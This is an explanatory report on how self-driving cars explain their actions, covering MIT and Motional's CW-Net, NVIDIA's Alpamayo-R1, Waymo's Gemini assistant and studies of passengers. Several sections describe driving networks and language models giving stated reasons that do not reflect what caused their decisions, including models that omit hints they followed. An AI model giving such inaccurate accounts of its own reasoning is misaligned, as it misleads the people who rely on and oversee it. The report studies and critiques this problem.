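Elimelech and colleagues assume that the same scene always produces the same crash, and Lu and colleagues make a similar assumption. On a real road, sensor noise and other drivers could change the result between runs, so replaying the scene once without an obstacle would not show whether removing it had changed the result. *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality in Stochastic Systems* (2025) addresses systems that involve chance, but the crash experiments do not yet use such methods.

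Definitions of actual cause rest on judgement. *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* (2026) notes that nobody can show that such a definition is intuitively right, except perhaps by trying it on examples such as the arsonists. It would be more useful to engineers to test whether people who receive the list of obstacles find and fix weaknesses faster. The crash experiments instead measured the size of the explanations, the effort needed to find them and how well they guided further searches.

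Engineers also produce these explanations after the event, rather than the car giving them while driving. In the October comparison, a search with 400 simulations mostly took between 7 and 20 minutes on a server processor, which is fast enough for an investigator but too slow to help a passenger during the drive. Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro's robot comes closer to explaining itself, because it finishes the slow part of its learning before it picks up a cube. After a failure it only has to search a table of probabilities, so it could explain the failure soon after it happens.

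## Explaining a neural network's driving: named concepts and stated reasons

Engineers have also tried to make a car's neural network produce explanations while it drives. Some route its decisions through a short list of named concepts, such as "close to cyclist". Others train it to write a sentence about the road before it plans a path. A driver can read either one quickly, but has more reason to believe the concept.

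The Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), from MIT and the robotaxi company Motional, uses named concepts. The finished paper, *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, appeared in *Nature* on 2 September 2026, almost two years after Kenny, Tomov and Shah (2024) posted an early version. Most of the paper's authors work for Motional, and according to *Autonomní auto podivně zabrzdilo u kuželu*, a Czech press report from Centrum.cz, they declare a patent application.

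### A layer between seeing and deciding

The planner in such a car turns data from cameras and laser scanners into an internal summary of the scene, which is a long list of unlabeled numbers. A final stage uses this summary to score possible trajectories, and the car follows the best one.

CW-Net sits between the summary and the final stage. It converts the summary into a score for each named concept, and the final stage has to choose a trajectory from those scores. According to MIT AeroAstro's *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the researchers trained it on 130 million example scenes, each labelled with several concepts. They also trained it to copy the original planner's decisions, so that the extra layer would not make the car drive worse. Tomov (2026) reports in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* that driving performance differed by less than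 1 per cent in a comparison with leading planners. He is a co-senior author of the paper and works for Motional.

A toy version with two concepts and two actions shows what it means for a concept to take part in the decision. Let *c_v* be the score for "approaching stopped vehicle" and *c_b* the score for "close to cyclist", both between 0 and 1. Suppose the final stage calculates

*score(stop) = 2c_v + 3c_b*

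*score(drive on) = 1*

and takes the action with the higher score. (The real final stage is far more complicated, and all these numbers are invented.)

| Scene | *c_v* | *c_b* | Score for stopping | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A van has stopped ahead | 0.9 | 0.05 | 1.95 | Stop |
| The road is empty, but the network registers a stopped vehicle | 0.8 | 0.05 | 1.75 | Stop |
| A cyclist is ahead, and the network registers her | 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.9 | Stop |
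| A cyclist is ahead, and the network does not register her | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.35 | Drive on |

On the empty road, lowering *c_v* from 0.8 to 0.1 would make the car drive on. The stop therefore causally depends on the concept. If a separate network had instead labeled the scene and printed "approaching stopped vehicle" on a screen, changing the label would not change what the car did.

MIT and Motional call such explanations causally faithful. The claim is sound for the step from concepts to trajectory, but it doesn't guarantee that the concepts are correct or that each score reflects only the concept it names. On the empty road, the explanation is faithful even though the vehicle it cites does not exist. Because the network also learns to copy the old planner, it could use small differences in the cyclist score to encode information about the bend ahead, a problem that researchers on concept-based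 models call leakage. A driver who reads "close to cyclist: 0.12" would not know that the last digit was about the bend.

The wrapped planner's concepts explain the car's behaviour if that planner is driving. It learned to make the same choices as the original planner, but it may make them for different reasons. If a company let the original drive and showed the driver the wrapped planner's concepts, those concepts might not explain why the car acted as it did.

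### The cone, the parked cars and the cyclist

The researchers put CW-Net in a Motional robotaxi and drove it on a private track with an experienced safety driver. They used an earlier, experimental planner with known gaps, so there were flaws for the explanations to reveal.

In one place, the car kept stopping near a traffic cone, and the driver blamed the cone. The display showed a high score for "approaching stopped vehicle", although no other vehicle was stopped there. When the researchers removed the cone, the car stopped at the same spot again.

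The car still stopped after the cone was removed, so the driver was wrong to blame the cone. Deleting an obstacle from a simulated track can rule it out as the cause of a crash in the same way. But the test did not prove the display right, because many other causes would also have made the car stop without a cone. The evidence that the car stopped for an imaginary vehicle is the network's design, in which the concept scores determine the trajectory. A direct test would replay the approach with only that vehicle's score set to zero. Tomov adds that the planner was "hallucinating" the vehicle because of its past training data. This may well be right, but a concept score cannot show why the network produced it.

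The car also stopped repeatedly near a passenger pick-up area, this time with a raised score for "close to another vehicle". The driver changed the car's position relative to some parked cars, the score fell, and the car drove on. This was the most practical explanation on the track because it gave the driver something to do. But Kenny and colleagues used a variant of CW-Net for this test in which the concepts do not feed the decision. Moving the car changed all the planner's inputs, so the score and the decision could have changed together without one causing the other. The explanation was still useful to the driver, but an explanation that plays no part in the decision is not guaranteed to help at the next pick-up area.

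The cyclist test matters most for safety. The car stopped whenever it came near a cyclist, so the driver assumed that the planner was accounting for the cyclist. But the driver then noticed that the cyclist concept stayed almost inactive, and became more cautious around the cyclist. Later analysis showed that the planner had been choosing trajectories that would have hit the cyclist, and that a separate emergency braking system had stopped the car each time.

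Published accounts differ on what was wrong. MIT's announcement describes a model that was not properly configured to detect the cyclist. The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* is more exact and agrees with Tomov's account. It reports that the car's perception system had detected the cyclist, but nobody had set up the experimental planner to receive information about cyclists. An engineer who relied on MIT's account would start by checking the sensors, even though they were working.

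A low score for a concept could also mean that CW-Net is bad at recognising it. Concept accuracy was weak in places in the 2024 version, and Centrum.cz reports that the cyclist concept performed worse than others in the published study. If the concepts feed the decision, the reason for a low cyclist score hardly matters to the driver. Whether the planner never received the cyclist or the concept layer failed to detect him, the final stage has no information about him and will not stop for him. If the concepts only describe the decision without affecting it, the reason does matter, because the planner might be handling the cyclist well while the display fails to show it, and the driver would be needlessly cautious.

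These events are demonstrations on a closed track with a safety driver. They show that the explanations can correct a wrong idea about a real car, but not how often they would do so.

### Predicting what the car will do

The researchers measured the effect on people online, using recordings. According to The Rundown, one study in the published paper had nine experts from Motional and 30 non-experts. Another compared concept explanations with information about speed and steering, and analysed 99 participants after excluding people who failed attention checks. The earlier 2024 version reported a study of 120 people.

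According to MIT's announcement, the explanations significantly improved people's ability to predict the vehicle's behaviour. In the 99-person study, predictions also improved for surprising events, and Centrum.cz reports that the improvement was largest where the car's behaviour went against people's first intuition. An explanation should help in these cases, since people already understand routine actions such as stopping at a red light.

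The comparison with speed and steering is a good feature of the design, because participants in a study often do better when the screen gives them anything to look at, and here both groups had something. Like the Carnegie Mellon route study, this one scored people's answers. However, the setting was easier than a real drive. Cameras recorded the public-road scenes in Las Vegas while a person was driving, so the planner never controlled the car in them. The participants also could not take over or come to harm.

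The researchers describe CW-Net as a proof of concept, tested with one type of planner in a limited set of scenarios. Nobody has yet shown that it prevents crashes. The researchers also found that drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities on the display. The driver in the cyclist test had several chances to notice a low score because she made repeated approaches. On a street she might have only one, and a low score is easy to miss because it is the absence of a signal.

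### Reasons that sound human

Drivers can understand a sentence like "I am slowing down because the van ahead has its hazard lights on" much more easily than a list of concept scores. Engineers can train a network to produce such sentences from examples of people explaining how they drive. The danger is rationalisation, which means producing the kind of reason a person would give, regardless of what made the machine act.

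Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) set out to produce rationalisations, which *Rationalization* defines as explanations of an agent's behaviour as if a human had done it. They had people play Frogger, a video game about crossing a busy road, and explain their moves aloud. They then trained a network to translate the state of the game and the chosen move into a similar remark. People were more satisfied with these rationalisations than with an agent that only announced its moves or one that reported the numbers behind its choice, although only the numbers had a direct link to the agent's computation.

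*Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, by Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018), extended the problem to cars. It distinguishes rationalisations from introspective explanations, which reflect what the controller used. To make their explanations more introspective, the researchers tied the text generator to the parts of the image that the steering network was attending to. Their training sentences came from people who had not driven the cars but watched nearly 7,000 dashcam videos and wrote down what the driver was doing and why. If a driver braked because she had dropped her phone while a pedestrian stood on the kerb, the sentence would have been about the pedestrian. A network trained on such sentences learns what an observer would find reasonable, which is different from why the car braked, even when a human was driving.

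### Writing the reason first

Newer driving models write the reason before they choose the path, so the words could in principle influence the driving. Engineers call them vision-language-action models because one network takes in camera images, produces text and outputs a movement. In NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), for example, a general model for text and images writes a short chain of causes, and a second component then generates the path.

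Suppose a delivery van blocks half the lane. The model might first write "Move left to pass the van that is blocking the lane", then generate a path that swings left. NVIDIA trained it in stages:

1. The model learned to output trajectories as well as text.
2. It learned to write reasons from a data set that people and automatic labelling tools had built together. Each entry starts from one driving decision and links it to things visible *before* the decision, so that the explanation cannot draw on what happened afterwards.
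3. Reinforcement learning then rewarded good outputs. One reward came from a large language model that graded the reasoning, another from the quality of the path, and a third from agreement between the two.

To calculate the reward for agreement, software converts the planned path into simple actions such as braking or steering left, then checks whether they match the actions in the text. NVIDIA reports that reinforcement learning improved this agreement by 37 per cent and the graded quality of the reasoning by 45 per cent. Both are relative gains, so they don't show how often the text and the path still disagree. In road tests, the model responded in 99 milliseconds, which is fast enough for driving.

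It is useful to check that the stated action matches the action in the path, because a car that announces a left turn and goes right is confusing and dangerous. But this check does not test the stated reason. In Motional's cyclist example, the car would have passed if it had output "Stopping for the cyclist" and then stopped, even though its planner had no information about the cyclist. The model that grades the reasoning might not have marked this down either, because a cyclist is a good reason to stop.

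NVIDIA also found that in difficult scenes the model planned up to 12 per cent more accurately than a version that output only trajectories. The improvement might come from the model using its stated reasons to plan, but it could equally come from training. Learning to write about the van may make the network more sensitive to vans, which would improve its driving even if the sentences it wrote on the road had no effect on its planning.

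### Changing the reason and watching the car

If a stated reason *R* produces the action *A* in a scene *S*, the influence runs from scene to reason to action. The words and the action will also agree if the scene produces each of them separately. To tell these cases apart, a tester has to keep the scene fixed and change only the reason. In the notation of causal inference, where *do* marks something the tester sets by hand, she compares

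*P(A | S, do(R = r))* with *P(A | S, do(R = r′))*

Here *r* might be "A van is blocking the lane, move left" and *r′* might be "The lane is clear, keep straight". If the car moves left just as often with either sentence, the sentence did not affect the decision.

In *More than Meets the Eye?*, Song and colleagues (2025) ran a blunter version of this test on driving models. They trained models to reason in words and then plan, using data that kept the reasoning separate from basic information such as the car's own motion and its navigation instructions. Removing the basic information sharply lowered the planning scores, while removing the reasoning made little difference. When planning, the models also attended more to the basic information than to their own reasoning. Song and colleagues propose that such reasoning is a by-product of training, not a cause of the plan.

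This is the most damaging result for stated reasons in driving, but it may not apply to every model. The researchers trained their own models and did not test Alpamayo-R1, which was rewarded for agreement between its stated reasons and its path. That reward might make the path depend more on the reasons, or it might teach the model to write reasons that match a path it would have taken anyway. The published figure for agreement is consistent with both possibilities.

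Engineers can also train a model directly to connect its driving to language. *SimLingo* (Renz, Chen and colleagues, 2025) pairs one traffic scene with many different instructions, each with its own path. The model cannot get the path right from the images alone, so it has to use the words. However, these instructions come from outside the model, and a model could learn to follow them without learning to follow sentences it has written itself.

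Studies of language models outside driving give little reason for optimism that a model's stated reasons match how it reached its answer. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues cut a model's written reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, then checked whether the final answer changed. It often did on some tasks and hardly ever did on others, so a model that passes on one kind of problem may fail on another. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues added a hint about the answer to the question and looked at cases where the model followed it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of those cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. Both models date from early 2025, and quiz questions are very different from driving, but the same kind of test would work there. A tester could add a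 cyclist to a simulated scene, see whether the planned path changes, and then check whether the explanation mentions the cyclist.

Named concepts are easier to test because there are only a few of them and each is a number. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) describes a method related to CW-Net that tests the concepts during training. Like CW-Net, it leaves the original network unchanged and adds a concept layer and a new final stage that imitates the original's decisions. During training, the software changes the internal representation of one concept at a time and compares the output before and after. Three penalties push the network towards concepts whose removal affects the output (necessity), whose presence is enough to affect it (sufficiency), and whose effects do not depend on one another (independence). A separate procedure then intervenes on the concepts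 to measure their effects. The paper's claims cover only how the concepts affect the output within the wrapped model, not how the scene affects the decision.

Perfect faithfulness can make a car less safe. A car that always acted on its stated reason would drive straight at a pedestrian whenever the text said the road was clear. Braking for the pedestrian it could see would be safer, but its explanation would then be wrong. CW-Net has the same trade-off. Because its final stage depends on the concepts, its plan doesn't account for a cyclist the concepts miss. On the track, an independent braking system made up for this, but a car with such a system needs to explain that system's interventions too. The message "Emergency braking stopped the car; the planner had chosen to continue" would have explained the cyclist incident to the driver.

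### Whether a false reason is worse than none

Explaining driving in sentences has strong but limited advantages over scoring a fixed list of concepts. A language model can describe things that nobody thought to put on the list. If a sofa falls off a lorry, the model can name the sofa, while CW-Net can only show which of its concepts the sofa activates. A sentence can also connect a cause to an action, whereas a driver reading a row of scores has to make that connection herself.

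One objection to this is that a plausible false reason is worse than no reason. Tomov similarly contrasts explanations that people can understand with explanations that are accurate. In the cyclist test, for example, the driver already believed, without any explanation, that the car was stopping for the cyclist. "Stopping for the cyclist" would have confirmed that belief and left her less likely to be ready when the backup failed. The faithful explanation was useful because it was implausible. Text trained to resemble human reasons will tend to leave out such oddities, since no human driver stops for a cyclist without having noticed him.

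The harm a false reason does depends on who receives it. An engineer can treat it as a guess and test it, as the researchers did when they removed the cone, and she loses an afternoon if it is wrong. A safety driver has only seconds and would probably accept it, as most people in the drone study did. The objection therefore seems right for safety drivers, at least until someone shows that changing a particular model's sentences changes its driving. The next section covers studies of the effect on passengers, who usually cannot intervene at all.

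An explanation can be both fluent and faithful. A template could turn concept scores into a sentence, such as "Stopping: the planner registers a stopped vehicle ahead", without a language model that might embellish it. Better still, the software could compare the planner's concepts with the perception system's list of objects and alert the driver when they disagree. In the cyclist test, the perception system detected the cyclist but the planner did not, so the car already had the information needed for this comparison, much as the Lion Air aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors. A driver is far more likely to notice "Cyclist detected, but the planner is not responding to him" than a concept score that stays low. The check would still miss the sofa unless someone had given it a name in advance.

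## Explaining to passengers: robotaxis and driving-simulator studies

In the summer of 2026, Waymo put a talking assistant, Google's Gemini, into its newest robotaxi, the Ojai, but Gemini cannot explain the car's driving. Riders can press an icon on the screen and ask it to cool the cabin, find a coffee shop or tell them about a monument they are passing. According to Waymo's *Say hi to new Ojai in-car experience*, Gemini operates independently of the company's driving software, the Waymo Driver, and "does not have access to real-time driving data". If a rider asked why the car had braked hard, any specific reason Gemini gave would be a guess.

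### What riders can find out

Riders can also look at the screen or contact Waymo's staff. The Ojai's screens display key information about the trip, or very little of it if the rider chooses Calm Mode. The most detailed description of Waymo's channels comes from the standing instructions for an unreleased version of the assistant, which Wong found in the code of Waymo's app and published in *Waymo Is Working on a Gemini AI Assistant. Here’s the System Prompt*. Dataconomy's *Waymo robotaxis may get Gemini AI in-car assistant* (2025) dates her post to 24 December 2025. The instructions mention a route map, an arrival time and CarView, a three-dimensional picture of what the car perceives. They also mention on-screen buttons for pulling over and for calling support staff, whom riders can also reach through the app.

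CarView shows a rider what the car perceives but doesn't explain why the car acts as it does. If it shows a pedestrian at the kerb when the car stops, the rider will probably conclude that the car stopped for the pedestrian. That inference can be wrong, as in Motional's cyclist test, because the planner may not be using everything the car perceives.

The prototype's instructions forbade Gemini to explain, confirm, deny or comment on anything the car was doing, or on any reported accident. If a rider complained about a manoeuvre, Gemini had to give a general assurance about safety and direct her to the app's feedback channel. If she nervously remarked that something seemed close, Gemini had a scripted reply that the Waymo Driver sees all around the vehicle and keeps a safe distance by design. The instructions did allow general answers, for example that the car uses lidar, cameras and radar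 to see.

These rules may not apply to the released assistant. When Wong published them, a Waymo spokesperson said only that some of the features the team was working on might never reach riders. The released assistant differs from the prototype in at least one way, because it can pass on a spoken request to pull over, while the prototype could only point a rider to the pull-over button. In its announcement, Waymo promises "journey information" and "Waymo education" but does not describe how Gemini responds to a question about the driving.

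### Why Waymo might keep the two apart

Waymo's announcement gives no reason for the separation, and neither does Google's *Waymo is bringing Gemini into its custom Ojai vehicles* (2026), which repeats that Gemini works "entirely independently of the Waymo Driver". Waymo comes closest to a reason in the prototype's instructions, which said the assistant's role was "not to be a spokesperson for the driving system's performance". InsideEVs' *Entra, parla, rilassati*, an Italian press report, infers that the separation is for safety, because it prevents experimental features and passengers' inventive prompts from affecting braking or routing.

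That is a good reason to block commands from Gemini to the driving software, but it does not explain why Gemini receives no driving data. A one-way link from the driving software would let Gemini read why the car had stopped without letting it influence the car.

Two other reasons for silence seem likely, though both are inferences. A language model might turn a fragment of driving data into a fluent but false explanation. A car's remarks about a collision might also become evidence against the company, or contradict what the company tells regulators. Fixed sentence templates would largely prevent invented explanations, but they would not remove the legal risk. Staying silent to avoid that risk protects the company more than the rider.

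### Announcing the action or giving the reason

Experiments suggest what people would gain if the car explained itself, but they measure several different things. Trust is the rider's attitude that the car will serve her goals even though she is uncertain and vulnerable. Comfort is how she feels during the ride. Understanding is how well she grasps what the car is doing and why. Reliance is what she does, such as watching a film or pressing the pull-over button. A message can improve one of these and leave another unchanged or make it worse.

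Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014), in *Why did my car just do that?*, compared telling drivers what their car was doing with telling them why. In a simulator at Stanford, 64 university students drove a 12-kilometre course themselves, but the car braked automatically for hazards such as debris or a jaywalker. About a second before it braked, one group heard "Car is braking" (a "how" message), another heard "Obstacle ahead" (a "why" message), and a third heard "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead". The fourth group heard nothing.

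Students who heard a reason rated the car higher on a set of adjectives such as "helpful" and "reliable", with an average score of 24.3 against 21.4 for those who did not. Hearing a reason accounted for about 7 per cent of the variation in scores (a partial eta squared of 0.07, calculated from the published test statistic), a moderate effect. Students who heard only "Car is braking" drove worst, straying over the edge of the road 2.81 times on average, against 1.06 times for those who heard both the action and the reason. Koo and colleagues suggest that hearing only what the car was doing made drivers feel that the car was in charge, so they became passive even about steering, which was still their job.

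The combined message was the safest, but the students liked it least. Koo and colleagues report that it made the students anxious, perhaps because it contained too much to take in at once.

Both results are uncertain. The experiment measured six aspects of safe driving, and only the road-edge result was significant. It would fall just short of significance after a standard correction for testing six measures. The emotion figures are inconsistent, since higher scores are supposed to mean better feelings but the group described as feeling worst has a higher average than the group described as feeling best. The preference for reasons is more useful for robotaxis than the driving result, because robotaxi passengers don't steer.

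### Before or after the manoeuvre

Koo's messages all came before the car acted. *Look Who's Talking Now* (Du, Haspiel and colleagues, 2019) tested whether that timing matters. Each of the 32 participants rode in four versions of a simulated self-driving car. One gave no explanation, one explained before acting, one explained afterwards, and one explained and then asked for approval.

People trusted the car more and preferred it more strongly when it explained its actions beforehand, but their anxiety and mental workload did not differ. Lionel Robert, one of the researchers, told the business magazine DBusiness that explanations after the fact "don't seem to do much" (*Trust in Autonomous Cars Increases When Vehicles Explain Actions Before Executing*).

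Du and colleagues summarise earlier studies whose results disagree, and timing may explain some of the disagreement. In a 2016 experiment by Koo and others, alerts before the car acted reduced drivers' anxiety and increased their sense of control. In a 2018 experiment by Körber and others, the car explained its actions only after it had asked the driver to take over. Drivers felt they understood the system better, but their trust did not significantly increase. A driver who learns that the car gave up control because it could not read the lane markings, for example, understands the car better but has no new reason to trust it.

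An early explanation also works as a warning, so its advantage might come from the time to prepare rather than the reason. In the 2014 study, every message came early, but only those with a reason raised the students' ratings of the car, which hints that the reason matters. A direct test would compare "Slowing down soon" with "Slowing down soon for roadworks".

The evidence suggests that a robotaxi should explain a planned lane change or detour in advance. It can explain an emergency stop only afterwards. Even if that later explanation doesn't increase the rider's trust, she can still learn from it whether to stay in her seat or get out.

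### When to say nothing

A car that comments on everything soon annoys its passengers. *When2Talk* (Hamid, Li and Liang, 2026) compared a car that spoke at every event with a more selective one. The 41 participants wore a virtual-reality headset and sat in the passenger seat of a simulated self-driving car. At different points they watched the road, did a phone task with regular breaks, or watched a video on the phone without breaks. The selective car spoke at once, waited 20 seconds or stayed silent, according to rules the researchers had set in advance.

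After each event, participants rated the car's behaviour from 1 to 7. In each pair of figures below, the car that always spoke comes first and the selective car second.

| Event | Passenger's activity | Selective car | Interruption | Usefulness | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing | Watching the road | Silent | 3.68 / 1.49 | 4.71 / 2.39 | 5.29 / 4.63 |
| Work zone | Watching the road | Silent | 3.90 / 1.63 | 3.85 / 2.51 | 5.05 / 4.71 |
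| Emergency vehicle | Phone task with breaks | Spoke at once | 1.90 / 2.46 | 5.88 / 5.93 | 5.88 / 5.56 |
| Later arrival time | Phone task with breaks | Waited | 4.02 / 2.56 | 3.98 / 4.22 | 4.44 / 4.88 |
| Blocked drop-off point | Watching a video | Waited | 4.34 / 2.51 | 5.10 / 4.78 | 4.73 / 5.00 |
| Mild slowdown | Watching a video | Silent | 4.39 / 2.20 | 3.56 / 2.44 | 4.29 / 4.98 |

Overall, participants found the selective car much less intrusive. The average difference was 1.07 times the standard deviation of the participants' individual differences. Usefulness fell by a similar amount (1.17), but only because of the events at which the car stayed silent. Delaying a message made it less intrusive without significantly reducing its usefulness, so delay seems the better choice whenever the information can wait.

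Average trust was almost identical, at 4.95 for the car that always spoke and 4.96 for the selective one. Participants who already trusted self-driving cars tended to have more trust in the selective car, while those who distrusted them tended to have more trust in the one that always spoke (a correlation of 0.72), and the two tendencies cancelled out in the average.

Participants who wanted the car to speak often wanted confirmation that it had detected an event more than they wanted information about the event. One said that silence "removes useful evidence that the system detected the event". A message provides that evidence only if it depends on what the driving software registered. In the experiment, the messages were recordings attached to scripted events. In a real car, Motional's safety driver could have received the message "Cyclist ahead", based on the perception system's list of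 objects, while the planner was ignoring the cyclist.

The emergency vehicle event gives a rough idea of how much the ratings depend on context. Both cars played the same recording at the same moment, but participants rated the selective car 0.56 points more intrusive. They may have noticed the message more because that car was usually silent. The experiment also tested only one alternative treatment for each event, so it cannot show whether a delayed message about the pedestrian would have worked better than silence.

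Leaving visible events unexplained only suits passengers who can see them. *Designing for Dignity while Driving* (2025) reports that blind and low-vision people are used to trusting taxi drivers and strangers, but that this trust has limits. One participant wanted to know what a driverless car was doing "because you're throwing all your trust in it". For such a rider, a spoken message may be the only way to learn that the car has stopped for a pedestrian, and a picture on a screen is no substitute.

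### Details that reveal mistakes

Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024), in *A Transparency Paradox?*, tested whether passengers are better off with vague explanations that hide a car's mistakes about what it sees. "Stopping because of the traffic sign" is less informative than "Stopping because the traffic light is red", but it is less likely to be wrong. Similarly, a car that has mistaken a pedestrian for a cyclist can still truthfully mention a "road user".

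Each of the 39 participants took three simulated rides of about four minutes in a virtual-reality headset. One car gave vague explanations. Another gave specific ones with a single error, such as calling a car a van. The third gave specific explanations, half of which were wrong. All three cars obeyed the traffic rules and avoided collisions. Participants then rated their feelings from 1 to 7.

| Explanations | Errors revealed | Felt safe | Felt anxious | Felt like taking over |
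|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | None | 4.89 | 2.81 | 2.79 |
| Specific | 1 of 22 | 4.93 | 2.79 | 3.31 |
| Specific | 12 of 24 | 3.86 | 3.93 | 3.87 |

When half the specific explanations were wrong instead of one in 22, participants felt significantly less safe and more anxious, by about 1.1 points in each case. However, participants agreed only weakly on how the three rides ranked. Kendall's W, which ranges from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, works out at 0.10 for safety and 0.17 for anxiety. The wish to take over driving did not differ significantly between the two rides with specific explanations.

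The paper's summary also claims that passengers felt safer with specific explanations than with vague ones when errors were few. The data do not support this, because 4.93 and 4.89 are practically the same. The study does suggest that an occasional harmless error barely reduces how safe passengers feel, so a company with good perception software has little reason to prefer vague explanations. Every ride included explanations, so the study cannot show whether either kind is better than none.

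A passenger who hears a car repeatedly confuse pedestrians with cyclists has good reason to worry, even if nothing has gone wrong yet, so the rise in anxiety that Omeiza and colleagues call a transparency paradox is hardly paradoxical. The study did mislead its participants about the car, though, because the researchers had added the errors to the explanations afterwards and the driving was not faulty. A passenger cannot tell whether a mistake comes from the explainer or from the car's perception, and one participant concluded from the mistakes that the car "did not correctly understand the environment". A company that adds an unreliable explainer to a reliable car could therefore frighten its riders needlessly.

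### Trust the car has earned

In most of these experiments, higher trust counts as a success. Du and colleagues, for example, present distrust as an obstacle to the adoption of automated vehicles. But a rider who trusts an unreliable car is worse off than one who doesn't. Calibrated trust means relying on the car only as much as its reliability warrants, so an explanation should raise or lower a rider's reliance depending on how well the car is handling the situation.

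Suppose a rider could press the pull-over button in many situations, and the car can handle exactly half of them. The invented figures below show how often she would let the car keep driving.

| Message | When the car is coping | When it is not | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 60% | 70% |
| General reassurance | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| Faithful reason | 90% | 30% | 60% |

Reassurance makes the rider rely on the car most, but it doesn't help her tell the two kinds of situation apart. The faithful reason lowers her overall reliance and is much better for her. Failures are rare in a real robotaxi, so both messages would raise overall reliance from about 80 to about 90 per cent, and a study that measured only average trust would not show the difference between them.

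The prototype's scripted reply to a nervous rider is reassurance of this kind. She would hear that the car keeps a safe distance by design even if it had nearly scraped a lorry. Omeiza and colleagues cite research in which placebo explanations, which sound like reasons but give no real information, had positive effects similar to those of real explanations. If placebo explanations can raise trust, higher trust is poor evidence that an explanation was good.

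Kästner and colleagues (2021) therefore argue in *On the Relation of Trust and Explainability* that engineers should aim for trustworthiness, which is a property of the car, instead of trust, which is the rider's attitude. Explanations need not increase trust, as the mixed results above confirm, and they should sometimes reduce it. If an explanation reveals that a car keeps confusing cyclists with pedestrians, the rider's trust should fall. That explanation fails if the goal is trust, but it helps make the car trustworthy by exposing a fault that engineers can repair.

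One objection is that a trustworthy car does no good if people refuse to ride in it. This is a real drawback, especially for people who cannot drive. But it is a reason to show people evidence of the car's reliability, which only a reliable car can produce, rather than to reassure them whether or not the car is reliable. A more practical difficulty is that "make the car trustworthy" does not settle what the car should tell a passenger. Calibration is a better guide because it favours messages that would be different if the car had misjudged the situation. "Stopping for a cyclist" is one such message, provided that the planner's own data produced it.

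Telling riders how certain the car is may also help. Omeiza and colleagues recommend that cars communicate their confidence and limitations, and Hamid and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Helldin and others to support the idea that displaying uncertainty helps people better judge what a system can do. A passenger has fewer uses for this information than a driver because she cannot steer, but she can look up from her phone, ask the car to pull over, call support or choose another way home next time.

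An experiment can measure calibration only if the car sometimes fails and the researchers check whether people rely on it less when it does. Omeiza's simulated cars never drove badly, and Hamid's recordings always matched the event. The Carnegie Mellon route study and the tests of CW-Net come closer because they scored people's judgements against known answers, but nobody in either rode in a car that depended on those judgements.

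### After hundreds of rides

Regular robotaxi riders have far more experience of automated vehicles than most people in these experiments had. Of Hamid's 41 participants, all aged 30 or under, 33 had no experience of automated vehicles. Only two of Omeiza's 39 had ever been in one, and the ride in that study lasted four minutes. The sample data that Wong found in the prototype's instructions describe a rider with 732 Waymo trips. A rider with that much experience knows how the car behaves at junctions and does not need to hear why it stops at a red light. If Hamid's results carry over, she would also prefer a car that says less, because she presumably trusts the technology already.

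Short studies cannot show whether a daily commuter would keep paying attention to explanations. One that matters might come once in several hundred trips, and by then she may have stopped listening or switched on Calm Mode. Short studies also cannot show how errors add up. One wrong explanation per ride made no measurable difference in Omeiza's experiment, but at that rate a daily commuter would hear hundreds in a year. She might learn to ignore the explanations or gradually lose confidence in the car.

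Simulators leave out the danger as well. A participant who feels anxious in a headset knows that she cannot be hurt, and she feels no real braking. Koo and colleagues added a braking sound to make up for the missing motion. Online studies are even less like a real ride. *Blending Participatory Design and Artificial Awareness for Trustworthy Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) recruited 206 people through the website Prolific, gave them either more or less information from a car's interface, and asked them to choose an action and rate their confidence, comfort and trust. Their choices had no consequences. In 2023, Kim and others studied what to explain and when on a real road, and Hamid and colleagues cite their work as evidence that timing affects how people judge automated driving. Testing on a real road supplies the missing motion, but a single ride is still weak evidence of how passengers would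 respond after many rides.

Waymo provides around 500,000 paid rides a week, according to Digital Trends' *Waymo wants your next robotaxi ride to feel less like a taxi*, so it is well placed to study regular riders. It could give some riders short reasons for unusual manoeuvres and others none, then compare how often they request a pullover, call support or book again. Bookings would be a weak measure, because reassurance can increase them as easily as a faithful explanation can. A better test would have Waymo's engineers grade the manoeuvres afterwards as good or bad, then check whether the riders who got reasons were more likely to object to the bad ones.

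## Rules that require records or reasons

If companies do not volunteer reasons, regulators could require them. So far, the binding rules for automated machines mostly require records or general information, and very few entitle anyone to the reason for a particular action. The most detailed attempt to go further is IEEE 7001-2021, a voluntary standard on the transparency of autonomous systems from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. The AI Standards Hub's *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems* (2022) lists it as published on 4 March 2022 and free to read.

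*IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) explains the draft, which lists five groups who need transparency: users, the wider public (including bystanders), safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. Each group has its own scale from 0 (no transparency) to 5. To count as transparent, information must be honest, relevant to the causes of what the system did, and meaningful to the person who gets it. An assessor checks whether the system has the feature that a level requires.

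### A cleaning robot outside a ward

One worked example in the 2021 paper is a robot vacuum cleaner for hospitals from an invented company, nextVac. Suppose the robot stops outside a ward and a nurse wants to know why. The right-hand column below shows invented examples of the explanation she would get at each user level.

| User level | Requirement | What the nurse would get |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nothing |
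| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A page listing the reasons why it may stop |
| 2 | An interactive version of the manual | A simulation in which she can put obstacles in its path |
| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function | "I stopped because there is liquid on the floor." |
| 4 | A "what would you do if...?" function | "If a patient stepped out, I would stop until she had passed." |
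| 5 | A continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and context | An announcement about the spill as the robot stops, with more detail for a technician |

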